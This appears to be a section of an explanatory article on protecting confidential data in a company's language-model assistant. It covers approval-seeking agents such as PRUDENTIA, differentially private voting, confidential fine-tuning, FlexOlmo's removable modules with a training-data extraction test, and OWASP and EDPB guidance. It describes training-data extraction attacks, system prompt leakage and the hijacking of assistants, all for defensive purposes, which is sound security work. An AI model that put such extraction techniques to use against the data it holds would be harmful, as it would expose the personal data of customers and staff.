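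When an action is blocked, PRUDENTIA, an agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, requests a person's approval instead of abandoning the task. It also has access to the rules when it plans, so it can avoid breaking them. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1 percent of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES, an earlier design with labels, and 24.3 percent for an agent that had to request approval before every consequential action. The guarantee depends on correct labels and rules and on trustworthy tools. It also depends on people reading what they approve, which they may stop doing after many requests.

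### Examples hidden in a noisy vote

Sometimes the model needs many records but no particular one. The supplier might want to sort incoming emails into orders, complaints and returns, and put 100 old emails in the prompt as examples. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the answer. If $D$ and $D'$ are sets of examples that differ in one email, then for every set $A$ of possible answers

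$$P(A \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A \mid D') + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If both are zero, this becomes the no-leakage condition.

One way to achieve this is to take a vote. The software divides the 100 emails into 20 groups of five and runs the model once with each group. It counts how many times each answer appears, adds random noise to each count and returns only the answer with the highest noisy count. Changing one email can move at most one vote from one answer to another, so Laplace noise with scale $2/\varepsilon$ is enough to achieve this with $\delta = 0$.

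With $\varepsilon = 1$, no answer becomes more than 2.7 times as likely because of one email. The noise reverses a 16-to-4 vote about 0.5 percent of the time and an 11-to-9 vote 28 percent of the time. The protection weakens with each answer. By the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$s add up, so after ten answers the limit is a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Writing a whole letter this way could take a vote on every token. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several methods based on differential privacy, including one that uses votes, and notes that privacy protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

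The supplier should put all of one customer's emails in the same group. Otherwise a phone number that appears in six emails could influence six votes. The method also protects only the answer. The model still processes every example, and anyone who runs it can read them. If a salesman asks what Harlow wrote last week, noise strong enough to hide that email would make the answer useless.

### Customer emails in the weights

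Every user of the fine-tuned model gets the same weights, so no permission check applies, and the company has to protect the emails before or during training. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) remove repeated sentences and mask whatever a detector identifies as confidential. They then train normally on the sentences that seem harmless, and train on the rest with a differentially private method, which adds noise to the weight updates.

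They compare the resulting model with one trained on a mask in place of the secret, and use $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to limit the difference. If the detector misses a fraction $\gamma$ of the secrets, masking lowers the limit from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\log\big(1 + \gamma\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a detector that misses 5 percent of secrets, the effective $\varepsilon$ is about 0.28. This figure averages over the secrets the detector catches and those it misses, so a customer whose phone number it misses has only the original protection of $\varepsilon = 2$.

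With removable modules, a company can still decide to exclude data after a model has been trained on it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks. Each data owner copies the public model's sub-networks and trains the copy on its own data, while the public part stays frozen. The owner then hands over the trained module and a vector that the router uses to choose it, but not the data. If the operator later deletes the module and its vector, the remaining modules have never been trained on that owner's data.

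The full FlexOlmo model had a public module and seven others, for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. These averages give an improvement of 24 percent, which doesn't match the 41 percent in the paper's abstract. Keeping the data separate seems to have done little harm to performance. In a smaller comparison with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news module made the full model worse at writing news but hardly affected other tasks.

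Shi and colleagues also tried to extract the training data. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
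| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Separate model trained further on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

So the module makes extraction harder than ordinary training does, but 0.7 percent is still about 70 documents. The attack was also mild and did not use fine-tuning to recover more. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for owners of sensitive data.

Deleting the module protects the data much better than the unlearning methods that retraining undid, because the data never entered the remaining modules. However, an optional last step tunes the router with all the modules present, so the other owners' vectors could keep a slight trace of a deleted module. Skipping this step lowers the average score only to 51.3. Deletion also doesn't help if the same text is in the public data or if someone has kept a copy of the module.

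The supplier could train a module on the customer emails and activate it only for staff who are allowed to read all of them. Removing one customer's emails would require retraining the module. The company's emails would also contain far less text than the 50 billion tokens used to train each FlexOlmo module, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well.

### What official guidance asks

Yang and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put system prompt leakage on its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends storing keys and passwords elsewhere and enforcing permissions with code outside the model. By this standard, a leak is a serious problem only if the prompt contained secrets or security controls.

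The main European text on personal data in model weights is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Board decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the chance that a user could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

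National authorities judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, and at tests against known attacks. A model that anyone can download needs to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can use. The Board set no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether an extraction rate of 0.7 percent would pass. The developer of an open-weight model would have a weak case if it relied on suppression alone, since fine-tuning is an obvious way to try to undo it.

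If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data but then made the model truly anonymous, the Board considers that EU data protection law would not apply to its later operation. In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published advice on how to carry out and document the analysis of whether a model is anonymous. The advice lists robust filters around the model among the possible measures, so suppression may carry more weight in that analysis when users can reach the model only through a company's own service.

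### The supplier's assistant

The supplier could divide its four kinds of data like this:

| Item | Where it should sit | Who could recover it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier key | In a vault, with a proxy that adds it to approved requests | Whoever runs the vault or proxy, and the courier | The ability to book couriers |
| Staff records | In the personnel database, retrieved with the user's permissions | Staff who may already read them, and an attacker who hijacks their assistant | Records with permissions that are too broad |
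| Contract template | In the context, without negotiating notes | Anyone who can use the assistant | The whole text |
| Customer emails | In the mail archive, retrieved with the user's permissions | Staff who may read them; if the company fine-tunes on them, possibly any user | Details that a detector missed before any fine-tuning |

An outside company that hosts the model can also read everything that enters the context, including the records and the template. The key is the only thing it cannot access, provided the supplier runs the vault and the proxy itself.

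The fine-tuned model is the hardest to justify. The company wanted it for its tone, but a page of writing advice with a few invented emails might produce much the same tone. When a salesman needs to know what Harlow wrote, the assistant can check that he is allowed to read the email and then retrieve it. If Harlow later asks the company to delete its correspondence, an employee can delete it from the archive, along with any copies in the search index and stored answers, without changing the model.
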